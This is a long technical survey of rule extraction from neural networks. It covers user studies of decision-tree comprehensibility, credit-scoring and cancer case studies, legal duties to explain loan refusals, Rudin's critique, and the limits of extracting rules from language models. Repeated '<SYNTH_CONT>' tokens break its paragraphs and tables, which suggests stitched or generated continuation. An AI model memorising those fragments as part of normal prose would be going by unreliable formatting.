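Almost everyone could follow a tree to its answer. Learning something new from a tree was much harder, and experience mattered more. Data-mining experts were right 89% of the time on the last task, compared with 64% for students. People who extract a model to discover patterns in their data need this skill, and testing only whether they can use a tree to classify examples would not reveal the difficulty.

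How far down the tree people had to read mattered most when they answered a single question. In 13 of 18 comparisons where the tree's other properties stayed the same, people took significantly longer to classify an animal when they had to read further down. When people rated whole trees, however, the number of leaves predicted their ratings best, with a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.74 for the sum of the depths of all the leaves and 0.57 for the tree's depth.

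An auditor who has to take in the whole tree should therefore care about the number of leaves, while a loan officer with one applicant should care about the length of the path. This gives some support to average path length, the measure used in tree regularization, although Piltaver and colleagues did not test that measure directly. The correlations come from only 11 trees, and on average people rated none of them as difficult.

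Presentation affected comprehensibility about as much as size did. Participants compared pairs of trees on a scale from −3 to 3, with 3 meaning that one was much more comprehensible. On average, they favoured a tree with four leaves over one with ten by 1.92, a coloured diagram over plain text by 2.31, and a tree with meaningful feature and class names over one without by 1.54. Counting leaves ignores names, so a tree over "hidden unit 7" and "filter 212" would score as well as an equally large one over income and debts. Statements containing "not" also took longer to check and led to more mistakes, and this effect was larger than that of depth or the number of leaves.

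### New concepts cost more than extra rules

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), Lage and colleagues measured how much different kinds of complexity made rule sets harder to use. They wrote their own rules about which meals or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people online and kept 367, excluding the rest mostly for failing the practice questions. With the rules in front of them, participants worked out a recommendation, checked whether a given recommendation was correct, and said whether changing a fact would change that answer.

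The table gives the estimated extra time per answer, counting only correct answers:

| Change to the rule set | Meals | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more rule | 1.0 s | 1.2 s |
| One more item in each conclusion | 1.6 s | 2.4 s |
| One more new concept | 5.9 s | 6.0 s |
| Defining the concepts separately by name | 7.9 s | 13.0 s |
| One more repetition of the relevant facts | 0.9 s | 1.9 s |

New concepts and defining them separately had statistically significant effects in both settings, while repetition had no significant effect in either. According to the text, the two measures of size had significant effects only for meals, but the reported p-values point to medicines instead. None of the changes significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so any difficulty probably showed up as extra time.

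Lage and colleagues were surprised to find that people in their experiment were faster when each rule contained the full definition of a concept than when the concept was defined once and then referred to by name. In lending, for example, such a name might be "has a financial cushion". The result suggests that rules may be slower to use when a method keeps intermediate concepts, as in the rules from KBANN networks or the unmerged logic programs of Trieu and Son. This may not apply to people who use the same concepts every day. The concepts were new to the participants, and Lage and colleagues cite another study in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes made people faster.

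People took about 9 to 21 seconds longer to judge whether changing a fact would change a recommendation than to work out the recommendation itself, and they were less accurate. A refused loan applicant would want to know something similar, such as whether smaller debts would have changed the decision. A computer can answer that quickly from a tree, so a lender would do better to supply the answer along with the tree.

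### Predicting a network from its tree

None of these results shows that a tree helps people predict a network. Lage and colleagues wrote their rules by hand, Allahyari and Lavesson used models learned directly from data, and Piltaver and colleagues used both learned and hand-built trees. None of the three studies included a network that the readable model could misrepresent.

In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks to predict incomes, house prices and heart disease from four or five features, then extracted CART trees by fitting them to the networks' predictions. The trees had at most 16 leaves and matched the networks' predictions in about 97% of cases. Forty-three university participants predicted the network's output twice for each of 20 cases per task, first without the tree and then with it.

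One group could only read the tree. A second group wrote and edited the rules, which the software converted into a network. A third group did the same but could also ask the software to improve the thresholds or rearrange the tree. These are the shares of cases on which people predicted the network correctly:

| | Read only: without tree | With tree | Editing: without tree | With tree | Editing with suggestions: without tree | With tree |
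|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 66.6% | 77.1% | 80.6% | 87.5% | 81.4% | 91.9% |
| House prices | 61.6% | 61.9% | 82.5% | 89.6% | 80.6% | 87.6% |
| Heart disease | 60.5% | 74.4% | 89.2% | 92.8% | 84.4% | 93.9% |

The read-only columns matter most for extraction. If the trees were as faithful on these cases as on average, someone who followed them would have scored about 97%. People with the tree on the screen scored between 62% and 77%, even though the trees were small and had high fidelity. On house prices, the tree barely helped them.

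Part of the reason may be that participants did not believe the tree. Chen and colleagues had deliberately given them background rules from data whose patterns conflicted with those in the network's data. One participant objected that more bedrooms led to a low predicted price "when logically it should be high". A loan officer with firm views about borrowers might likewise predict what they think the network should decide instead of what it will.

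Both editing groups did much better, but they were predicting a different model, one shaped by their own rules. One participant said, "I know the rule well because I created it." The result therefore does not show that editing helps anyone understand a network already in use. Editing also made the network worse at its original task, where accuracy was 78.9% for the read-only group's networks, 59.8% after editing alone and 69.9% after editing with suggestions. It made the network better on data that matched the background rules, where the corresponding figures were 49.5%, 71.4% and 75.7%. Whether editing is an improvement therefore depends on whether the people or the original data are right.

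### Shorter is not always more believable

Lage and colleagues report that Freitas reviewed the many papers that define interpretability by size and argued in 2014 that other measures deserve attention too. A model can be too simple. A tree that refuses every applicant has a single leaf and explains nothing. People also do not always find the shorter of two useful rules more plausible. "Approve if income is steady and the record is clean" may sound more sensible than "approve if income is steady", because the extra condition is a reason people expect a lender to have.

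In a preliminary study of 14 people by Chen and colleagues, most participants preferred rules that reflected their own reasoning to the rules they had received as a guide, even though the guide was more accurate. One participant said that "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic".

Martens, Vanthienen and colleagues score justifiability separately from comprehensibility and accuracy in *Performance of Classification Models from a User Perspective*. A justifiable model is consistent with what specialists know about the subject. For example, a lender would expect larger debts never to improve an applicant's chances of getting a loan, and can check a tree for branches where they do.

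An implausible rule can reveal a problem in the data. Lage and colleagues describe a model of pneumonia patients in which asthma appeared to lower the risk of death. Its developers noticed the rule when they inspected the model, and found that fewer asthmatic patients in the data had died because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A method that favoured believable rules might have left asthma out and hidden the problem. It could also hide a real discovery, since a new finding may look wrong at first.

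None of these experiments measured how well people spot errors, which is the ability an auditor most needs. The best evidence comes from individual cases in which specialists knew what to look for and ran further tests, as when Jacobs and colleagues found shortcuts in network-traffic models. Feeling well informed may even make errors harder to spot. Lage and colleagues cite a study of clinical decision support in which very detailed explanations increased people's trust but made them rely on the system too much. Short explanations, or none, prevented the over-reliance but lowered trust.

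## Has extraction been useful in lending and medicine?

Many of the arguments for rule extraction, and much of its test data, come from lending and medicine. Most studies in both fields use stored records, which can show whether the rules match a network and predict known outcomes, but not whether a loan officer or doctor makes better decisions with them.

### Rules from three sets of loans

Baesens, Setiono and colleagues (2003), in *Using Neural Network Rule Extraction and Decision Tables for Credit-Risk Evaluation*, compared three methods on a public set of 1,000 German loans and two sets from Benelux lenders, Bene1 (3,123 applicants) and Bene2 (7,190). One method was TREPAN. Another, Nefclass, trains a special network that corresponds to fuzzy rules. The third, Neurorule, is unrelated to the 2026 method of the same name. It works on inputs that are already yes-or-no facts, such as "income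 above 719 euros":

1. Train a network with one hidden layer, and prune connections as long as accuracy holds up.
2. Group each hidden unit's activations into a few clusters and replace every activation with its cluster's value.
3. Find rules that predict the answer from these values.
4. Find rules that predict each value from the inputs.
5. Substitute the second set of rules into the first.

On Bene1, this produced five rules for bad risks, and any applicant who matches none of them is classified as good. One rule classifies an applicant as a bad risk if the loan is for cash and runs for more than 12 months, and the applicant has at most 12.40 euros in savings and has been a client for three years or less.

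| Accuracy on test cases | German | Bene1 | Bene2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned network | 77.8% | 71.9% | 74.1% |
| Neurorule | 77.2% (4 rules) | 71.9% (6 rules) | 74.1% (7 rules) |
| TREPAN | 74.0% (11 leaves) | 71.9% (11 leaves) | 74.0% (9 leaves) |
| C4.5 rules, learned from the data | 74.3% (17 rules) | 70.1% (17 rules) | 73.5% (27 rules) |

Neurorule's rules were almost as accurate as the network they were extracted from, and there were far fewer of them than C4.5 produced. The gains in accuracy are less impressive. About 70% of the German and Bene2 applicants and 67% of the Bene1 applicants were good risks, so approving everyone would have been nearly as accurate. Neurorule correctly classified only ten more of the 334 German test applicants than C4.5 did, and its lead on Bene2 was about half a percentage point.

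Baesens and colleagues then turned the rules into decision tables like the lender's. A table covers every combination of conditions, so a gap in the rules appears as a column with no decision, and a contradiction appears as a column with two. This is a practical advantage for a credit manager, but they did not test whether managers made better decisions with the tables.

### Simpler rules, different decisions

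Researchers are still looking for short credit rules. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) starts from an equation for loan default and simplifies it in stages. One version is a 17-point scorecard that flags a loan at 11 points. High total interest received and low total payment add 5 points each. A long time since the last payment and a small last payment add 2 each, and three other conditions add 1 each. The simplest version flags a loan if at least 6 of the 7 conditions hold.

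The two versions can give different results. A loan with high interest received, low total payment and a high-income borrower scores 11, so the scorecard flags it, but the simple count does not because the loan meets only three of the seven conditions. Of the 128 possible combinations, the scorecard flags 39 and the simple count flags 8. Many of these combinations may be rare, but a lender would need to check how often the results differ on real loans. Several conditions concern payments the borrower has already made, so a lender can use these rules to monitor existing loans but not to decide on new applications.

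### Breast cancer rules that doctors could adjust

In *REM*, Shams, Dimanov and colleagues present rule extraction as a way to involve doctors in a model's decisions. They used stored records of 1,980 breast cancer patients to distinguish ductal from lobular tumours and to predict whether a tumour has oestrogen receptors. They extracted the rules with REM-D, the more efficient version of DeepRED.

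| | Ductal or lobular | Oestrogen receptors |
|---|---|---|
| Network accuracy | 88.2% | 95.7% |
| Rule accuracy | 88.6% | 92.1% |
| Fidelity | 88.4% | 92.6% |
| Median number of rules | 137 | 103 |

More than 100 rules about gene activity seem too many for clinicians to comprehend, although Shams and colleagues consider these rule sets comprehensible. On the first task, the number of rules ranged from 6 to 240 across the five divisions of the data, yet the smallest set was right on 88.5% of cases and the largest on 88.8%. Calling every tumour ductal would have been more accurate than either these rules or ECLAIRE's on the same task.

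The rules captured some known biology. The gene CDH1 tends to have low activity in lobular tumours. Nearly 80% of the lobular rules that included CDH1 put an upper limit on its activity, and all the ductal rules that included it put a lower limit. An oncologist could recognise this pattern and take it as a sign that the network had learned real biology.

REM lets a doctor name important genes, then ranks rules that use those genes higher. In the published test, Shams and colleagues picked four genes at random and treated them as an expert's preferences. Three of the four then appeared more often among the top 70% of rules. Their example explanation for a single patient also used an invented patient with random values. The experiment shows that the software responds to preferences, but not that doctors' preferences improve its predictions.

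*LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination* (2025) describes a rule from earlier work on breast cancer that linked the density and volume of calcifications to cancer. A radiologist considered the rule risky without further evidence, because the radiologist's own version also required an irregular shape. The rule came directly from data rather than from a network, but a doctor could criticise an extracted rule in the same way.

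### Querying a network about liver cancer

*Extracting Rules from Neural Networks with Partial Interpretations* (Persia and Ozaki, 2022) uses records of 165 liver cancer patients, 102 of whom survived for at least a year. Only eight records were complete, so the method allows "unknown" as a value. It runs the network on individual cases and builds rules from the outputs. It then compares the rules with the network on random cases and uses any case where they disagree as a counterexample to improve the rules.

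The rules disagreed with the network on 5.8% of random test cases. These cases were artificial, so the result does not show how well the extracted rules would predict survival for a new patient. The network was also not trained to predict survival in the usual way. Persia and Ozaki turned each patient's record into a rule in which the patient's other facts imply the last one. They then generated artificial cases and trained the network to recognise which of them broke any of these rules.

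The rules were also very long, with around 40 variables each. Twenty of them exactly matched rules that Persia and Ozaki had made from the records, so each of those 20 is essentially one patient's record. Extracting the rules took about 60 hours. Learning a tree from the same network took about 120 hours, but the tree differed from the original rules on 8.4% of cases, slightly less than the 9.2% for the extracted rules.

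### Better predictions can mean worse explanations

In their 2026 NeuroRule study, Kodavanti and colleagues used stored data on breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes. They set aside patients with unusually high or low measurements, trained networks on the others, and tested the extracted rules on both groups. For the unusual patients, the rules were more accurate than the network in seven of nine comparisons. In one heart disease test, the rules were right for 85.7% of these patients and the network for 71.9%.

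This supports using the rules for diagnosis. But the rules and the network must have disagreed on at least 14% of those patients on average, so the rules were a poor guide to the network's predictions. If a hospital kept the network and showed doctors the rules as explanations, they would often not match the network's predictions for its most unusual patients.

### From stored records to actual use

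None of these lending and medical studies documents a bank or hospital using extracted rules in its decisions. Doctors came closest in the tree-regularization work on sepsis and HIV, where a few specialists commented on the trees. To test clinical benefit, researchers would have to compare patients' outcomes when doctors made decisions with and without the rules.

The evidence for models designed to be readable has a similar gap. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* evaluates a network that explains its predictions by comparing a mass with earlier cases. Testing at several sites is stronger than splitting one data set, but this study is also retrospective.

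### What lenders must tell a refused applicant

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to explain refusals. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Telling applicants only that they did not reach the required score is not enough. According to the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored. India's central bank also requires lenders to give the main reasons for a refusal in writing, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

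The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice explained what this means on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data.

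A complicated formula does not meet this requirement, because the explanation must be concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. A company that invokes trade secrets must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

The EU's AI Act adds further duties for high-risk systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness or give them a credit score, but not systems for detecting financial fraud, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. The duties for these systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

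The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 86, which gives a separate right to an explanation of individual decisions, is outside those sections. But it applies to high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are postponed, so its effect on lenders before December 2027 is uncertain, although the GDPR already applies.

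### Can an approximate tree give the real reasons?

A tree can match a network's decision without correctly explaining it. Suppose the lender uses the shorter tree that approves only homeowners with steady incomes. A renter with a steady income, a clean record and large debts applies, and both the tree and the network reject the application. The tree rejects it because the applicant does not own a home. But the network would approve the same renter without the debts, which are not part of the tree. The applicant would not learn that clearing the debts, which might be much easier than buying a home, would change the network's decision.

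*ReasonX* illustrates both kinds of explanation with a hypothetical bank. It finds the rule that led to a refusal and compares it with a rule for approval, which shows what would have to change. Users can add constraints, for example to exclude changes that an applicant cannot make. If the bank's model is a network, these answers come from a tree that imitates it, so the bank should check the suggested change with a single query to the network before telling the applicant.

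A lender can also get reasons for a decision without a tree. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) shows this on a simplified version of the German data with ten yes-or-no facts. The method removes one fact at a time and uses a solver to check whether any values of the removed facts could change the network's decision. If they could, it puts the last one back. Four facts were enough to guarantee that the network would class one applicant as a good risk. This reason is exact for the network, but removing the facts in another order can produce a different one. The network had only a single layer, and such checks can become very slow for larger networks.

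Even when a model is fully known, the main reason it refused an applicant can depend on which other applicants are used for comparison. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) compares a refused applicant with approved ones and divides the difference in score among the features. When the comparison group had payment histories more like the applicant's, heavy use of revolving credit became the largest factor, even though the model had not changed. In the US, the commentary to Regulation B allows some of this variation by accepting comparisons either with applicants who narrowly passed or with all applicants.

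At best, extraction suggests possible reasons for an individual refusal, which the lender then has to confirm on the model that made the decision. An exact conversion doesn't need this check for the cases it covers, but its reasons may involve dozens of weights, which is unlikely to satisfy a court that wants a concise explanation.

### Rudin's objection

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use readable models instead. Her argument implies that a lender or hospital should replace the network with a small extracted tree if the tree does nearly as well. A tree that does worse than that must differ from the network in ways that matter, so it is a misleading explanation of the network.

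Rudin claimed that people often assume too quickly that a problem has no accurate small tree, though she did not claim that every problem has one. One of her examples was a short list of rules based on age, sex and previous offences, which predicted re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts.

A defender of extraction can reply that a network helps to find a better tree. TREPAN beat C4.5 in this way in the 1990s, using extra queries. The results of Kodavanti and colleagues allow a newer test, because they evolved rules from the data and from the network's answers with the same search method. These are averages over three data sets with three divisions each, for patients without extreme measurements:

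| | Longer rule sets | Short rule sets |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from the data | 83.8% | 84.7% |
| Learned from the network's answers for real patients | 84.4% | 84.7% |
| Learned from its answers for random inputs | 80.6% | – |

The networks averaged 86.4%. Learning from the network helped in seven of nine comparisons for longer rule sets, but in only four of nine for the short ones people might read. The averages for short rule sets were the same, so someone who wanted short rules for these problems could have learned them directly from the data. Rules learned with random queries were worse than those learned from the data every time.

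Better tree learners weaken the reply further. Part of TREPAN's advantage over C4.5 may have come from the way C4.5 chooses its questions one at a time, a limitation that solvers avoid when they search for the best small tree. A fair test would compare an extracted tree with an optimal tree of the same size trained on the original data, but none of the lending and medical studies above includes this comparison.

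But a complex model can still help find a good small tree. In 2022 Rudin and several colleagues used ensembles of trees to suggest thresholds and narrow the search for an optimal small tree, which made the search much faster. The person making decisions then uses only the small tree, which avoids the problem of explaining one model with another.

A lender might not lose any accuracy by avoiding neural networks. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), random forests and XGBoost, which both combine many trees, predicted credit risk better than every network tested. The paper describes their usual advantage over logistic regression as material but not overwhelming. One suggested explanation is that debt ratios and credit grades suit models that split on thresholds. However, a combination of hundreds of trees is also hard to read, so a lender still has to choose between explaining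 a complex model and using a small tree.

Networks have recently improved on small tables. Hollmann and colleagues reported in 2025 that TabPFN, a network trained in advance on millions of artificial data sets, outperformed tuned tree ensembles on tables of up to 10,000 rows. TabPFN reads a new table of examples as input instead of adjusting its weights to it, so extraction methods that query the network suit it well, but methods that read rules from weights do not. If such a network clearly beat the best small tree on a medical problem, a hospital would have a reason to accept a model it cannot read. Any small tree extracted from the network would leave out whatever produces the extra accuracy.

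The other reply is that Rudin's objection is about which model to choose, whereas a regulator investigating a lender's refusals has to examine the network that made them, even if the lender should have used a tree. But an auditor who suspects from an extracted tree that the lender penalises renters still has to test this on the network, because even a tree with perfect fidelity can be wrong about what drives the decisions, as the VPN example showed.

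## Why has extraction not scaled to language models?

Thrun doubted in 1995 that every network has a compact set of rules, and wrote that networks are "their own best description". His robot-arm network had five hidden units, while modern language models have billions of weights. So far, researchers have extracted rules only for parts of these models or for single tasks.

### Completing a sentence

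A language model predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given the text "Anna grew up in Montreal and now works for a bank in Toronto. At home she speaks", a good model gives "French" a high probability and "English" a lower one. Reproducing that with rules raises several problems that do not arise with the lender's five facts.

A single token means little out of context. "Bank" could be a lender or the side of a river, and "speaks" suggests that a language may come next, but not which one. By contrast, "steady income" means the same thing for every applicant, so a decision tree can usefully split on it first.

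A language model's output is also much larger than a choice between "approve" and "refuse". The model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which typically has between 30,000 and 100,000 tokens according to *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026). With a vocabulary of 50,000, a tree with 1,000 leaves would have to store 50 million probabilities. Comparing the tree and the model only on their most likely token is easier, but ignores the probability the model gives to a token such as "English".

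Word order matters too. If Anna grew up in Toronto and works in Montreal, the text contains the same words, but "English" becomes more likely. A tree that tests only which words occur cannot distinguish the two texts. Phrases preserve the order, but there are too many of them. Singh, Askari and colleagues (2022), in *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training*, point out that even a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10¹² three-word phrases. The stretch from "Montreal" to "speaks" is 13 words long, and the same vocabulary allows 10⁵² phrases of that length. Few long phrases recur, so a rule about one would almost never apply again. In a financial news data set that Singh and colleagues used, 91% of the three-word phrases in the training data appear only once.

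The network's own units are not much better as a vocabulary for rules. As in older networks, each unit may help represent several unrelated concepts, so no single unit is likely to represent "a French-speaking city appeared earlier". Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate these concepts into features. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 768 activations per token at each layer, and one widely used autoencoder represents them with 24,576 features.

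Finally, the model has to store the fact that people in Montreal mostly speak French. Suppose it has learned the main language of 10,000 cities, and the rules' default language is correct for half of them. A faithful rule set must then name the other 5,000 cities. Putting all the French-speaking cities into one rule reduces the number of rules but not the number of names. At the same rate, a million such facts would require half a million names, however good the extraction method. This estimate assumes that no fact can be worked out from the others, that the model has learned them all correctly, and that the rules have to cover all of them. The last assumption fails for a narrow task, because most of the stored facts are irrelevant to it.

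### Rules for attention features

Most current language models are transformers, which use attention heads to bring together information from different parts of a text. At each token, a head scores that token and the earlier ones, and takes a weighted average of the information they carry. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of every head in GPT-2 small, then looked for rules that predict when each resulting feature is on. They describe three kinds of rule:

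- A skip-gram rule applies when one thing appears anywhere before another. For example, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" makes "English" more likely.
- An absence rule has the opposite effect. If the city is Montreal, "speaks" does not lead to "English".
- A counting rule depends on how often something appears. One feature in the first layer responds more strongly when a text repeats the word "games".

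The method reads skip-gram rules from the weights. For each output feature, it calculates how strongly each input feature at an earlier token would promote it, and how much attention each feature at the current token would direct to that earlier token. That gives about 604 million possible pairs of input features, so the method keeps only the 100 earlier features that promote the output most and, for each, the 100 current features that attend to it most. It ranks these 10,000 pairs by their weights or by their effect on a small sample of text, and predicts that the output feature is on if any of the top pairs occurs.

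Around 100 skip-gram rules described most features well. Some features need far fewer, such as one that is active mainly when "then" follows "If". But the test was lenient because it included few texts that resemble the ones that activate a feature but do not activate it themselves. Half of the examples were the texts that activated the feature most strongly, and the other half were random texts that did not activate it.

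Near misses are important because many rules require a word to be absent. One feature activates at the end of web addresses, when "com" follows "://", unless "twitter" also appears and draws the attention away. Friedman and colleagues found such exceptions for many features even in the first layer, although they give the share as over a quarter in one place and over a third in another. When they added the distracting words to texts, the features' activations fell. A person who looked only at texts that activate a feature would probably never notice its exception, but a rule can reveal it.

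The rules predicted features less well in later layers and needed more conditions there. First-layer rules can refer to words, but later ones have to refer to features from earlier layers. The method also assumes that one feature at each token is enough to determine whether an output feature is on. It does not name the output features, so the rules predict when an unnamed feature is on rather than when the model will predict a word such as "English".

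They also leave out the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately between the attention layers. A transcoder could help here because it learns to produce a layer's output from its input, using a small number of active features (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). A sparse autoencoder only reconstructs activations at one point. The transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 features for each layer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that a transcoder can predict a layer's output without using the same mechanism, and may then fail on unfamiliar text. Rules extracted from a transcoder could therefore mislead in the same way as the tree for VPN traffic.

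GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and Friedman and colleagues used 2,048 features for each. At 100 rules per feature, a full set of attention rules would contain about 29 million rules, slightly more than the roughly 28 million weights in the attention layers. This estimate is rough, because simple features need fewer rules, later layers need more, and the researchers chose the number of features. Even so, a rule set about as large as the layers it describes is close to what Thrun had in mind.

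### Matching predictions with n-grams

An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens. Older language models predicted the next token by counting which tokens had followed the same few tokens in the training data. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) tested how often rules based on such counts make the same prediction as a transformer.

Each rule looks at up to seven of the most recent tokens and keeps, drops or ignores each one. Ignoring a token means that any token may stand in its place. The rule then gives each possible next token the probability

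number of times the pattern precedes that token / number of times the pattern occurs,

based on the training data. In one children's story, the transformer had to continue a sentence that began "Roxy loved to". It predicted "play", and so did a rule that ignored the name and looked for any sentence starting with one token and then "loved to". The story actually continued with "climb".

| | Children's stories | Wikipedia |
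|---|---|---|
| Weights in the transformer | 160 million | 1.4 billion |
| Agreement, using the longest match in the training data | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| Agreement, using the best rule for each token | 78.9% | 67.7% |

For the strong result in the last row, Nguyen chose the best rule by comparing every rule's probabilities with the transformer's and taking the closest. Someone without the transformer's prediction would not know which rule to use, so Nguyen calls the result a description, not an explanation. The longest-match rule can be applied without that prediction and could replace the transformer, but on Wikipedia the two agree less than half of the time.

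These rules also need very large tables of counts. The stories contain 480 million tokens, so counting every sequence of up to seven tokens could produce as many as 3.4 billion entries, about 21 for each weight in the transformer.

Later researchers have mostly used n-grams to study how transformers learn and work, not to replace them. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) cites evidence that during training, a model's predictions come to resemble single-token frequencies first and the frequencies of longer n-grams later. Nguyen had seen a similar progression, with predictions moving away from the shorter rules as training went on. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) identifies small sets of weights inside transformers that predict the next token from the current one alone. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models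 Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, argue that the best transformers predict too well to match human reading times, because they learn statistics more complex than n-grams.

### Rules for a single yes-or-no task

Extraction works much better when a language model is used to answer only one question, such as whether a message is spam. That question has only two possible answers, and most of the facts stored in the model are irrelevant to it.

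Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *J-Miner*, extract rules from small language models that they had trained further for tasks like this. They use the model's activations at each word of the text to score every word in its vocabulary, and note which words score highest. A variable such as "bad" is on if "bad" is among the top words anywhere in the text. The method picks the variables that best separate the model's "yes" answers from its "no" answers, and combines them in a weighted sum. The table gives the fidelity of rules with 16 variables, next to rules with 16 words that literally appear in the text:

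| | Constant answer | Words in the text | Internal variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 50.0% | 92.3% | 98.3% |
| Formal or informal | 51.5% | 78.7% | 95.3% |
| Toxic comments | 57.2% | 61.0% | 90.5% |
| Film reviews | 52.2% | 69.8% | 89.5% |
| Sentiment of short texts | 56.2% | 62.3% | 84.3% |
| Sarcasm | 54.8% | 66.3% | 75.0% |

The internal variables average 88.8%, and a single variable reaches 76.7%. Logical rules with at most five conditions average 86.0% and are easier to follow than a weighted sum. The result does not depend on this way of naming activations. On four of the tasks, sparse autoencoder features gave 91.7%, compared with 89.9% for the word-named variables.

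An auditor would still have reason for caution, because the rules reproduced only 66.2% of the models' 281 errors on the test texts. The variables' names can also mislead, because when a variable was on, the word it was named after was absent from the text about 90% of the time. In the comment "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", "soooo" turned on the variable "amazing", although "bad" and "worse" outweighed it. The variables do have some connection to the model's behaviour, since deleting the words that had turned on the most influential variable moved the model's score in the expected direction 12 percentage points more often than deleting random words did.

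These rules explain only the last step, from the variables to the verdict, and a user has to run the language model to find out which variables are on. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a much smaller network to predict the variables from the text. With its predictions, the same rules agreed with the original model on 91.1% of texts, a higher rate than with the true variables. When they also trained the small network on the original model's verdicts, agreement rose to 93.3%, but the network predicted the variables, and so the reasons for each verdict, less accurately. Both versions got all 16 variables right on fewer than one text in five.

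Another approach is to write rules for the features themselves. *SAE-Xplainers* (2026) learns a rule set that predicts when each sparse-autoencoder feature is on, and tries different numbers of conditions to find a suitable length. It does this for a model of extreme events on Earth, whose inputs are easier to express as conditions than text is.

### Trees that ask about the text

A developer can also build a tree for a text task and use a language model to improve its questions. Singh and colleagues' Aug-Tree starts with a phrase that an ordinary tree learner would choose, such as "not good". It then prompts GPT-3 for 100 similar phrases and discards those that make the split worse. The question becomes "Does the text contain any of these phrases?", and the finished tree runs without a language model. Three doctoral students rated how well the added phrases matched the originals, with scores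 of 4.2 to 4.6 out of 5. But the trees were less accurate than a simple model that adds up a score for each phrase, and that model was 4 to 6 percentage points below a fine-tuned network.

*Tree Prompting* (Morris, Singh and colleagues, 2023) builds decision trees in which a language model answers a prompt at each node. With a LLaMA-2 model, the trees averaged 84.8% accuracy on 13 tasks, compared with 73.1% for a single prompt containing examples, and used an average of 6.6 prompts per text. The standard prompts consist of randomly chosen examples, so a reader learns little from them. Morris and colleagues also built trees whose prompts are written instructions, which are easier to follow.

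Grari, Arni and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, use plain yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient is coughing up blood. Each node starts with a generic question. A language model compares the texts that the question sorted correctly with those it did not, suggests what distinguishes them, and rewrites the question. After up to 20 rounds, the method keeps the version that best separates the classes. These are the accuracies with GPT-4.1 mini, using the better of two settings for the tree of questions:

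| | Asking the model directly | Tree over words | Tree of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | 61.2% | 78.8% | 82.3% |
| Spam | 95.7% | 92.7% | 99.5% |
| Attempts to get round safety rules | 93.6% | 92.8% | 98.8% |
| Customers leaving a bank | 52.8% | 63.2% | 68.7% |
| Film reviews | 95.7% | 66.8% | 96.3% |

The result depends on the model that answers the questions. With three other models, the trees for tuberculosis reached 68% to 70%, well below the tree over words.

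Aug-Tree, *Tree Prompting* and *ACT* all learn from the correct labels rather than from a language model's verdicts. They are therefore readable classifiers but don't explain an existing one, and they have accuracy figures but no fidelity figures. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) comes closer to extraction. It explains individual verdicts of a language model that judges whether prompts are harmful, for example "harmful because it asks about making a weapon, despite the video-game context", and then summarises many of these explanations as a general set of rules.

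When a language model answers the questions, the tree explains how the answers lead to a decision but not how the model arrived at those answers. How much this matters depends on the question. A doctor can check whether a patient's description mentions coughing up blood. But "Is this review positive?" contains the whole task of classifying film reviews, so a tree with only that question would be nearly as accurate as the full one and would explain nothing. Grari and colleagues also acknowledge that the model can answer inconsistently or make things up.

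### Is the vocabulary at fault, or the function?

One explanation for the difficulties is that the rules lack the right vocabulary, in which case better features would solve the problem. Gao and colleagues' results support this. With 16 variables each, rules over internal variables averaged 17 points more fidelity than rules over words. In *ACT*, the right questions also raised accuracy on film reviews from 67% to 96%. Nguyen suspects that a language model follows rules about categories of words instead of individual tokens, although nobody has found such a rule set. Extraction is much easier with a ready-made vocabulary, as in *Teaching a Tree to Recover*. Its tree splits only on evidence the system's designers had already defined, at thresholds they had set, so the rules read as if a person had written them.

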